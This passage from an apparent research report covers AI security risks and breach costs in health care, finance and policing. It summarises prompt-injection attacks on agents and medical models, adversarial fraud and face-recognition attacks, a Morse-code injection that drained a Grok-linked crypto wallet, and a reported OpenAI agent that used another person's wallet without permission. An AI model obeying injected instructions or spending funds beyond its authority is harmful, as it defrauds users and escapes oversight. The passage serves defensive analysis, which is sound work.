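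The problem is worse in Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tools to those the agent has selected for each step. When the agent was allowed to choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the rate on this benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of that improvement may have come from blocking tools that the agent would not have chosen anyway.

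### Rules, habits and open-ended work

CaMeL's designers accept that somebody has to write the security policies and keep them up to date. A rule can block legitimate invoices if it is too strict, or let the system pay false ones if it is too loose. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permission system, and he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to manage something similar.

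Progent has a language model write the rules for each task, with fixed rules from the organisation taking priority. This saves work, but the model's rules may not match what the task needs. In Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that still succeeded did so because the attacker's tool had a name and description very similar to those of a legitimate one. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check CaMeL's whole plan before any tool runs. If a plan would make a payment without a required approval, the checker returns the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The check catches such mistakes only if the organisation has stated the right rule.

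Approval can fail because people who see many requests start to accept them by habit. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Shi and colleagues reply that only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo added permissions and so needed approval. A busy user might still see many requests, since 20 tasks a day with ten rule changes each would produce about 12. Their stronger argument is that attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time even when every request was approved, although that result comes from a static test.

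The hardest objection to these designs is that some tasks can't be specified in advance. A user who asks an assistant to deal with whatever is in the inbox wants the emails to determine what it does, which these designs prevent. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks an agent can do safely.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks and consider the added security worth the lost flexibility. The trade is probably worthwhile for paying invoices, since a company can list the permitted steps and pass exceptions to a person. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available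 to approve their actions. It hopes that other AI agents will eventually do some of the supervising. An attacker might then try to fool the supervisor as well, so a company would still need fixed limits on what the two agents can do together.

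## What a breach costs in health care

An attack on a hospital's AI system can lead to a wrong clinical decision, expose patients' records, or interrupt care while staff shut the system down. Limiting an agent's tools can't protect a patient whose doctor acts on a model's false answer. Most experiments on medical AI study wrong decisions, but most published cost figures are for exposed records.

### Exposed records

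Criminals can use patients' details for identity theft, insurance fraud and other financial crimes, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. They already steal patient records through phishing and other ordinary means, and a language model that can read the records gives them another route. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a poorly secured assistant that lists every patient with HIV because a user told it to ignore its instructions. A hospital can reduce this risk by giving the assistant access only to records that its current user may open.

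The most widely quoted costs come from an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. For the 2026 edition, Ponemon studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $6.64 million in health care, the most expensive of 17 industries, compared with $6.3 million in financial services and $4.99 million across all sectors. The health-care average is 33% above the all-sector average, although IBM gives the difference as 25%. The all-sector average is 25% below the health-care average, which may explain the mistake.

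*Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes an upward trend in breach costs since the pandemic. The yearly averages support this for all sectors combined, but not for health care. The earlier health-care figures below come from HIPAA Guide's *Average Healthcare Data Breach Cost Increases to $9.23 Million* (2021) and Becker's Hospital Review's *Average cost of healthcare data breach, by year* (2024).

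| Edition | Health care | All sectors | Health care as a multiple of all sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.13 million | $3.86 million | 1.8 |
| 2021 | $9.23 million | $4.24 million | 2.2 |
| 2022 | $10.10 million | $4.35 million | 2.3 |
| 2023 | $10.93 million | $4.45 million | 2.5 |
| 2024 | $9.77 million | $4.88 million | 2.0 |
| 2025 | $7.42 million | $4.44 million | 1.7 |
| 2026 | $6.64 million | $4.99 million | 1.3 |

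The average cost of a breach across all sectors reached a record in 2026 after falling 9% the year before. The health-care average has fallen three years in a row, to 39% below its 2023 peak, and is now lower than in 2020 even before adjusting for inflation. In finance, the average fell from $6.08 million in 2024 to $5.56 million in 2025, then rose to $6.29 million in 2026.

Some of this movement may come from which organisations took part. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, and IBM warns that margins of error can't be calculated from its sampling. Health care made up only 2% of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition, or about 12. In a group that small, one breach costing $20 million more than usual would raise the average by about $1.7 million. The study also leaves out the largest breaches, and the 2025 edition included none with more than 113,620 records. HIPAA Guide notes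 that in 2021 IBM separately examined a handful of breaches of 50 to 65 million records, which cost an average of $401 million.

In the 2026 edition, 21% of breaches involved an attack on an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives average losses of $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct sensitive training data. These averages cover all industries and probably rest on few cases. In 2025, about 78 organisations reported AI incidents, and 17% of those incidents involved prompt injection, or about 13 organisations. Many AI incidents began with ordinary weaknesses, such as a compromised plug-in or a badly configured cloud service.

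IBM's figure of $6 million for "AI-enabled" breaches covers cases in which attackers used AI, for instance to impersonate someone, whether or not they attacked an AI system. IBM sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers. It reports that organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved $1.93 million per breach, but those organisations may also have been better prepared in other ways.

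### Wrong clinical decisions

Finlayson and Kohane (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that the way insurers pay for care gives people a reason to attack medical models. If an insurer pays for an operation only when its model finds disease in the patient's scan, a dishonest clinic could slightly alter a healthy scan until the model finds disease. Finlayson and Kohane fooled image classifiers in three clinical fields, with and without access to the models' internals. Finlayson and other colleagues brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science* in 2019.

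This kind of fraud needs no break-in, because the clinic produces the scan itself. Review by a clinician doesn't help if the clinician is the attacker. The insurer would need an independent check, such as a copy of the image sent straight from the scanner.

Models that read both text and images allow a simpler attack, in which the attacker writes an instruction on the scan. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer: three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image and added text telling it to report that the organ looked healthy. They put the text in the prompt, in the image or in an earlier image, and varied its size and contrast. They made 594 attacks in all.

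| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, the models were too unreliable to use alone, although the researchers had chosen images in which the cancer looked highly suspicious. Every image contained cancer, so the test couldn't measure how often an attack makes a model report a tumour that isn't there.

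Faint text, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers when the text was faint, fewer than without an attack, so it probably couldn't read the text. Adding a second copy of the model as a supervisor didn't solve the problem. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to behave ethically cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%, but similar instructions didn't protect the other three models.

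Some of the same researchers extended the work to surgical video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026). They tested models on 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a needle left in the body. Misleading text on screen throughout a clip cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. Text shown only briefly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy less, to between 71% and 73%.

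The attack could also create false alarms. When text falsely indicated bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on ten clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Under an attack meant to hide bleeding, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. These changes are uncertain because they are based on only ten clips.

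All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resisted injection much better in Gray Swan's general tests. It isn't clear how far that improvement carries over to surgery, where a false label can indicate that there is no bleeding without giving the model an instruction. A model that ignores every command on the screen could still treat the label as accurate, just as an agent with strict rules could still pay an inflated invoice.

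### Medical advice from chatbots

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested written advice in 12 scripted conversations. They ran each conversation on three small commercial models, three times with an attack and three times without. In the attacks, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions adapted a sales pitch to the patient's condition, and others cited invented studies and guidelines.

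The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of 108 ordinary ones. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the recommendation persisted two turns later. The potential harm varied widely. Attacks promoting red ginseng, a supplement whose sellers would have an obvious motive, worked all 45 times, and those recommending the opioid oxycodone worked 33 times out of 36.

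The researchers then tried to get three larger models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. They succeeded in all five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five successes in five attempts is still reasonably consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%, and the researchers tested only one scenario with these models.

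The test on larger models simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that changed the message before it reached the model. Code with that much access could usually also change the answer on the screen without fooling the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the models' weakness than of the danger from this route. An attack through a web page or document that the model reads would need less access but might work less often.

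There seems to be no publicly documented case of a patient harmed by an attack of this kind. In IBM's 2025 study, 21% of AI incidents involved model evasion, which would be about 16 organisations. IBM doesn't say how many were hospitals or whether any incidents affected treatment.

### Whether a clinician would notice

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people check critical decisions, but neither they nor the other researchers measured how many manipulated answers a clinician would catch. Few doctors would follow advice to prescribe thalidomide to a pregnant patient, and a surgeon would usually see bleeding that a model had overlooked, but advice to take ginseng for high blood pressure would look less alarming. Lee and colleagues say injected recommendations are hard to tell from a model's normal ones. A patient who consults a chatbot at home may have no clinician to check the answer.

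The harm also depends on when the clinician sees the model's answer. Suppose that 1,000 scans show cancer and an attack makes the model miss 890 of them, the rate for GPT-4o. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the model's answer, and finds 95% of the cancers it missed, would overlook about 45. One who sees the reassuring answer first, and finds only 70%, would overlook 267. With a model that misses 570, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second radiologist would still overlook 171. Under these invented detection rates, having the radiologist read the scans first prevents more missed cancers than switching models.

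Researchers could measure the real rates by giving clinicians the same scans with a correct AI answer, a manipulated one or none. They would also need to test systems that sort scans by urgency. A false all-clear could send a cancer patient to the back of the queue, delaying the diagnosis even if a radiologist later spotted the tumour.

### Interrupted care

Ransomware attackers profit from interrupted care by locking a hospital's systems and demanding money to restore them. Unlike attacks on medical AI models, ransomware attacks are well documented outside the laboratory. Bonderud (2024), in *Ransomware on the rise*, considers ransomware a key reason why health-care breaches cost more than others. The article names the attacks on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the US, and on the hospital chain Ascension. Those attacks disrupted ordinary computer systems and didn't depend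 on fooling an AI model.

An attacker could also interrupt care by making a hospital distrust its model. Clusmann and colleagues include blackmailers among the likely attackers. Suppose a hospital's model reads 200 scans a day, and a blackmailer proves that they have altered a few from the past month. If the hospital doesn't know which ones, it has to recheck all of that month's scans, about 6,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, leaving radiologists less time for new patients.

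IBM's estimates leave out most of the harm to those patients. The 2025 all-sector average of $4.44 million consisted of:

- $1.47 million for detecting and investigating the breach
- $1.38 million for lost business, including downtime
- $1.20 million for the response afterwards, including legal costs and fines
- $0.39 million for notifying people and regulators

Delayed treatment adds to these costs only indirectly, for instance when a patient sues the hospital or goes elsewhere. A hospital calculating its expected loss should therefore include harm to patients in the loss per successful attack. Suppose a shutdown costs a hospital $2 million and delays 500 treatments, and 1% of the delays cause lasting harm valued at $1 million each. The total loss is $7 million, of which the hospital may pay only $2 million. If it considers only its own costs, it will probably spend too little on prevention.

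### US rules for medical devices

US law requires manufacturers to address some of these risks before they sell a medical device. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It took effect on 29 March 2023, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Med Device Guide (2026) explains that manufacturers must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. They must also provide a list of the device's software components (a software bill of materials). Failure to comply is a prohibited act.

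In February, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) updated its guidance on how it expects companies to meet these duties. The guidance covers design, labelling and the documents that companies submit for review. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the duties in Section 524B are binding but the guidance's recommendations are not.

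Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a need for AI devices to have security controls for weaknesses that traditional software doesn't have. According to Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA medical device cybersecurity updates*, an FDA document on AI-enabled device software has a section on tampered training data and attacks on model inputs.

These rules don't set a maximum attack success rate. A list of components can help a hospital check a device for known software flaws, but not whether faint text on a scan will make the model miss a tumour. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, by contrast, explicitly cover inputs designed to make a model fail. A hospital buying a device in the US would need to ask the manufacturer for adaptive tests on the kinds of images it uses.

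The FDA's device rules probably also leave out a general chatbot that its developer doesn't market for medical use. Patients can still ask it whether a drug is safe in pregnancy and act on the answer without seeing a doctor.

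## What a breach costs in finance

A criminal who gets a stolen card past a bank's fraud detector has the goods or the money almost at once, whereas an attacker who alters a hospital scan may never learn whether it changed a diagnosis. Each time the bank accepts or declines a payment, the criminal can also use the result to choose the next amount or shop. IBM's average breach cost for finance mainly covers exposed data, so it doesn't measure money stolen this way.

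### Fraud detection

An attacker can change any pixel in an image but only some of the fields in a payment record. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the fields into three groups:

- those the criminal chooses, such as the amount
- those the criminal knows but can't change, such as the card number
- those the criminal can't see, such as averages the bank calculates from the past payments of the cardholder or the shop

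FRAUD-RLA is an attack program that uses reinforcement learning. For each stolen card, it fills in the fields it controls, submits the payment and learns from the result. It can't train beforehand, because every test is a real payment and a failure may get the card blocked. But the payment doesn't have to look normal to a person, since investigators see only the few that the fraud-detection software rates most suspicious.

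The researchers simulated 4,000 frauds against two detectors, a neural network and a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees). Each ran alongside a rule that rejected extreme values.

| What the attacker controls | Detector | Success rate, first 300 frauds | Success rate, all 4,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | Random forest | 15% | 75% |
| All fields | Neural network | 72% | 89% |
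| All except card and shop history, which are hidden | Random forest | 24% | 28% |
| All except card and shop history, which are hidden | Neural network | 80% | 97% |

The two detectors had caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud, 82% and 81%, but this didn't predict how well they would resist an attacker who learns. Hiding the history protected the random forest but not the neural network. If the criminal loses a card with each failed attempt, 4,000 attempts use up 2,880 cards at a 28% success rate and 120 at 97%. Real criminals would probably do worse, because banks update their detectors, while the simulated ones never changed during the attack.

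An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021), tested attacks that an ordinary customer could carry out. Customers can't edit past payments but can make new ones, so the attacks added purchases to the end of a customer's history. Six extra purchases cut a loan-default model's accuracy from 86% to 44%. The attack needed only a substitute model trained on other customers' data. However, a model trained to spot the added purchases recognised nearly all of them. The study covered models that predicted customers' ages, departures and defaults, not fraud.

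Some attacks that work in research would be harder to carry out against a bank. In *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an attack cut a simple model's detection rate for card fraud from 92% to 56%. The attack shifted 28 anonymised values that the data's publisher had calculated from the original records. A criminal at a checkout can't set those values directly, and may not be able to find a real purchase that produces them.

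In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits matter. They first required every altered record to be valid, so that a loan's monthly payment still matched its amount, interest rate and term. They then also locked the fields an attacker can't change, such as credit-bureau records. The table gives the average number of valid records on which the attack changed a neural network's prediction.

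| Test data | Records must be valid | Records must be valid and some fields are locked |
|---|---|---|
| Online card payments | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Loan applications | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |

Locking the fields an attacker can't control nearly stopped the attack on card payments, because the model relied mostly on those fields. It didn't help with loans, where the model relied heavily on what applicants report about themselves. The attack changed about 2,830 loan predictions with or without the locks, but with them, all the altered records were valid. Some of these changes may have turned good applications into bad ones, which would be useless to a fraudster.

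A weaker test would have missed the problem with loans. When the researchers ran an ordinary attack and then discarded the invalid records, only 3.7 successes remained on average. An attacker who keeps the records valid from the start finds hundreds of times as many. The attack had cut the model's score for ranking defaults ahead of good loans from 0.308 to 0.105, below the roughly 0.20 expected from a random order. Adversarial training raised the score to 0.316.

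### Identity checks

Banks that open accounts online often compare the photograph on an identity document with the customer's face. A liveness test then checks that a real person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the customer to blink or turn their head. Criminals can hold up a screen showing a fake video to the camera, or use software that replaces the camera's picture. The industry calls the second method an injection attack, but it is unrelated to prompt injection.

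In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN (2024), warned that banks had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that AI had probably produced, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. Some applicants tried to avoid a live check by claiming repeated technical problems. Banks often found the fakes only when they rechecked the documents, sometimes by searching online for the same face.

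India's cybercrime centre issued a similar warning in June 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026), criminals draw people into video calls through job or dating sites, record them blinking and turning, and use the recording to make a digital copy of them. Police in Gujarat arrested four people accused of passing liveness tests with fake blinking videos. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that the gang used the videos to change the phone numbers linked to victims' national identity records. The gang could then receive the victims' one-time passwords, open bank accounts and apply for loans in their names.

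Police in Spain accuse a man of trying 38 times to obtain digital certificates by posing as 30 people. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) says his face-changing software briefly failed and showed his real face. He targeted a company that issues certificates for legally recognised electronic signatures. The company is not a bank, but its certificates could help someone commit financial fraud later.

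Group-IB, a security company that sells fraud protection, counted 8,065 attempts to get past one institution's liveness tests for loans between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day. The count doesn't show how many succeeded. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports Group-IB's figures for what criminals pay, which are $10 to $50 for a deepfake image and up to $15 for a ready-made identity. An attempt using both costs $65 at the top prices. If a successful attempt brings in a $2,000 loan, the fraud breaks even when about one attempt in 30 succeeds, leaving aside other expenses.

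### When a person is deceived

In most published deepfake losses, the attackers did not defeat an AI defence. FinCEN's alert cites a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. A better liveness test at the bank would not have helped, because the call deceived a person who had authority to pay. Calling the real executive on a known number might have prevented the loss.

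The FBI's figures for 2025 also don't show how much money criminals took by evading a bank's models. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each. Investment scams, in which victims usually send the money themselves, made up $632 million of this. The FBI thinks the AI total may be too low, since victims can't always tell that a scammer used AI.

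Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) reports that, according to Interpol, AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa in 2025. This figure is broader still, since it could include anything from a fake face to a scam email written by a chatbot.

### Agents that pay or trade

The clearest thefts through AI agents involve cryptocurrency, where a program can send money without a bank and nobody can easily reverse the payment. Bankr is a service that trades and transfers cryptocurrency on written instructions. It automatically creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it, including the chatbot Grok's.

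In 2026, an attacker stole about $200,000 from the wallet linked to Grok, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply addressed to Bankr's bot. Grok could only post text, but the bot could make payments. It treated the reply as a command and sent 3 billion tokens to the attacker.

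Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned. To prevent this kind of attack, an earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies, but its developers left that block out of the newer version and restored it after the theft.

The cause of another breach, on 19 May 2026, is less certain. Bankr confirmed that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, and it promised to repay all losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the losses at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that three wallets linked to the attacker held $440,000, but says nobody had confirmed the total loss.

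Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, blamed this theft on an interaction between Grok and Bankr's bot. His post quoted an explanation from the bot's account, which is weak evidence if the bot wrote it automatically. One victim suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way, and Bankr warned users to check for malware. The Morse code theft can reasonably be counted as a prompt injection, but there is not yet enough evidence to count this one.

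An agent can also misuse money even when no attacker is involved. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that failed to get free tokens for testing an app, then used somebody else's wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. Limits on an agent's payments help against this too.

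The services between an agent and its model are another weak point. Many developers use routers, which pass an agent's requests to several companies' models and return the answers. A malicious router can change an answer so that the agent makes a payment that was not in the model's answer. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances, 2026) reports that University of California researchers tested 428 routers and found nine that added malicious code to tool calls. One router took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet. Some delayed their attacks until an agent had made 50 or more calls, so a short test would have missed them.

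### When one failure spreads

If many banks use the same fraud model, a criminal who finds a way past it at one bank can try the same method at the others. This is more reliable than using the method against a different model, where it might not work.

Suppose 20 banks each have a 5% chance a year of a failure that costs $10 million. Their combined expected loss is $10 million a year, whether they use separate models or share one. If they use separate models that fail independently, the chance of losing $50 million or more in one year is about 0.3%. If they share a model and all fail together, there is a 5% chance of losing $200 million. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so no bank has much reason to avoid a supplier that the others use.

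The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed reliance on a few suppliers among the main AI risks to the financial system in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms the same year and found that outside suppliers provided about a third of the firms' AI uses. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers.

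In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. Trading models could also respond to the same information by selling at the same time, driving prices down further. Both scenarios are hypothetical.

Parts of the scenarios have happened separately. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, including some at banks, without any attack. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. In the Gujarat case, a smaller example involving AI, the gang allegedly fooled one identity system and then opened accounts at several banks that relied on it.

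### Who bears the loss

Whether a customer gets the money back often depends on who authorised the payment. Under EU rules, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, although the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss. Someone who sends money to a scammer has much weaker protection in many countries. In the UK, however, banks have had to refund most victims of such scams up to £85,000 since October 2024, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

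A payment made by a hijacked agent doesn't clearly belong to either group. The customer allowed the agent to make payments but never agreed to this one, and the bank received a valid instruction. Customers of a service like Bankr may depend on its promise to repay them. In identity fraud, the victim may not even be a customer, and has to convince a lender that somebody else took out the loan.

A bank can try to recover its losses from the supplier of the failed model, but their contract often limits compensation. If a supplier charges $100,000 a year, limits its liability to one year's fees and causes a loss of $5 million, the bank bears $4.9 million.

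The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, holds financial firms responsible for meeting their duties even when they use outside technology. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and plan how to leave any supplier that supports an important service. They must also report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Larger firms that regulators select must have testers imitate real attackers at least every three years, and these tests could include adaptive attacks on the firms' AI systems.

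DORA also lets EU regulators supervise suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In November 2025, they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Regulators can fine a supplier that doesn't cooperate, but the fines don't compensate banks or their customers.

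## What a breach costs in policing

Police use cameras to find people, read number plates and check passports, and an attacker can cause two kinds of error in these systems. In a dodging attack, someone escapes recognition. In an impersonation attack, the system mistakes them for someone else, which can also send the police after an innocent person. If a false match puts an innocent person in jail, they can't get that time back, whereas a bank can refund a stolen payment.

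A face-recognition system turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It gives each pair of templates a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones. Even at a strict setting of one false match per million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs would return about ten wrong people.

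### Glasses, patches and phone screens

An attacker standing in front of a camera can't adjust individual pixels. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found the changes that fooled their networks averaged 1.7 brightness levels per pixel, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. So they put much stronger patterns on glasses frames, using smooth shapes and printable colours. Printing a pair cost about $0.22.

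Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They knew the networks' parameters. Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of images, though one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the networks. Each wearer also tried to impersonate two people. Four of these six attempts worked in at least 88% of images, and the other two in about 16%. With a confidence threshold added, those two never worked, but two of the other four still worked every time. The larger network recognised only 143 people, far fewer than a police database would contain.

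A system usually has to detect a person before it can recognise the face. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a patch about 40 centimetres square to hide the person holding it from a detector. When they added the patch digitally to test photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. A printed patch seemed to work on video, but they didn't measure how often. It had to be held in the right place, and it worked poorly against detectors with a different design.

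More recent work has tested a commercial camera whose internals the attacker could not see. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, tuned patterns on three public face-recognition models and displayed them on a phone held near the mouth. Across five volunteers, the better version of the attack stopped the camera from identifying the person 56% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for earlier methods. A blank screen or a random pattern didn't work. The attack is better suited to unattended cameras, because a guard would probably notice someone holding a phone like this.

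The same success rate per image helps an impersonator more than someone dodging a surveillance camera. The dodger has to succeed in every usable frame. If a pattern works 56% of the time and frames are independent, the chance of escaping recognition in all of five frames is only about 6%. An impersonator has to succeed in only one frame, so under the same assumption a 16% success rate gives about an 83% chance over ten frames. Successive frames look alike, so the real difference is smaller, but a dodging rate measured on single images still overstates how well the wearer would avoid a camera that records continuously.

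*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that many physical attacks also require special equipment or a pattern made for one person. *Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts a nineteenth-century stage illusion, using consumer electronics to create a reflection between the face and the camera. It fooled face recognition and two kinds of fraud detector at the same time, with varying success. The tests used open-source models, so they don't show how police systems would perform.

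### Stricter thresholds

Amazon advises police to use a confidence threshold of at least 99 out of 100 on Rekognition, its face-recognition service. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) got past that threshold 92.8% of the time on a standard set of photographs. For each person enrolled in the system, they submitted 100 chosen faces and recorded the similarity scores. They used the scores to estimate the person's template, much as distances from several landmarks help to locate a place on a map. A second program then generated a face to fit the estimate.

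An earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded only 13.9% of the time at a threshold of 90. On open-source systems set to one false match per million, the new attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time.

These were digital images, so the result doesn't show that a disguised person could fool a street camera. The attacker also needs similarity scores, which a police force can withhold from outsiders. Someone who wanted to frame an acquaintance could submit a real photograph of them instead, so the attack is more worrying for people whose faces the attacker has never seen. The scores alone reveal enough to make a usable likeness.

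### Number plates

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, printed a patterned border to fit around a car's number plate without covering it. The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI assistants wrote the code. One border reduced a plate reader's correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sun. Another made the plate reader report a chosen false number 14% of the time, and 18% at dusk.

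The false number differed from the real one by only two characters, so these figures are weak evidence about copying an arbitrary plate. The researchers tested the attack with one car and one open-source reader whose parameters they knew, and didn't try commercial systems. With a camera flash at night, the first border increased correct readings by 35%. The researchers argue that the border is legal in Texas, but no court has ruled on it.

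### Passports that match two people

Morphing blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both. One of them, typically someone entitled to a passport and with no criminal record, uses the blended photograph to apply for one. The passport office then issues a genuine document that both can use. If the second person is wanted by the police, a border officer who checks the name on the passport will find nothing, because it is the applicant's name.

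This has happened outside the laboratory. Busch (2023), in *Morphing Attack Detection*, describes German activists who obtained a genuine passport in 2018 using a photograph blending one of their faces with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. He also cites Slovenian police, who reported more than 40 cases in 12 months at Ljubljana's airport. European border inspectors have found over 1,000 cases, according to Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* nevertheless says the number of detected cases still seems low. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, say that nobody knows how common morphs are, and that ordinary border and immigration checks revealed the known cases.

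Some detectors look for traces of editing in the suspect photograph alone. Others compare it with a trusted photograph, such as one taken at the border. A passport office can also search its database for earlier photographs that resemble the new one. The table combines NIST's 2025 summary of the first two methods with its 2022 results for database searches.

| Method | Morphs caught by the best systems |
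|---|---|
| Suspect photograph alone, familiar morphing software | Up to 100% |
| Suspect photograph alone, unfamiliar software | Can fall well below 40% |
| Comparison with a trusted photograph | 72% to 90% |
| Database search, both people in the database | 92% |
| Database search, only the applicant in the database | 77% |

In May 2026, NIST researcher Mei Ngan said a leading comparison system would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Face recognition itself offers little protection against morphs. Over seven years, leading systems have become much better at matching ordinary photographs but barely less vulnerable to morphs.

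A 1% false-alarm rate can still create a lot of work. Suppose that 100 of 1 million passport applications contain a morph. The system would catch 72 of them and flag about 10,000 honest applicants, so only about one flagged photograph in 140 would be a morph. NIST's *FATE MORPH* ranks detectors at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the system would flag only about 3,000 honest applicants but miss more morphs.

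Ngan and Grother recommend preventing the fraud by taking the photograph in front of trusted staff. That stops an applicant from submitting an edited image, whichever software they used, but does nothing about morphed passports already in use.

### Reports and seized evidence

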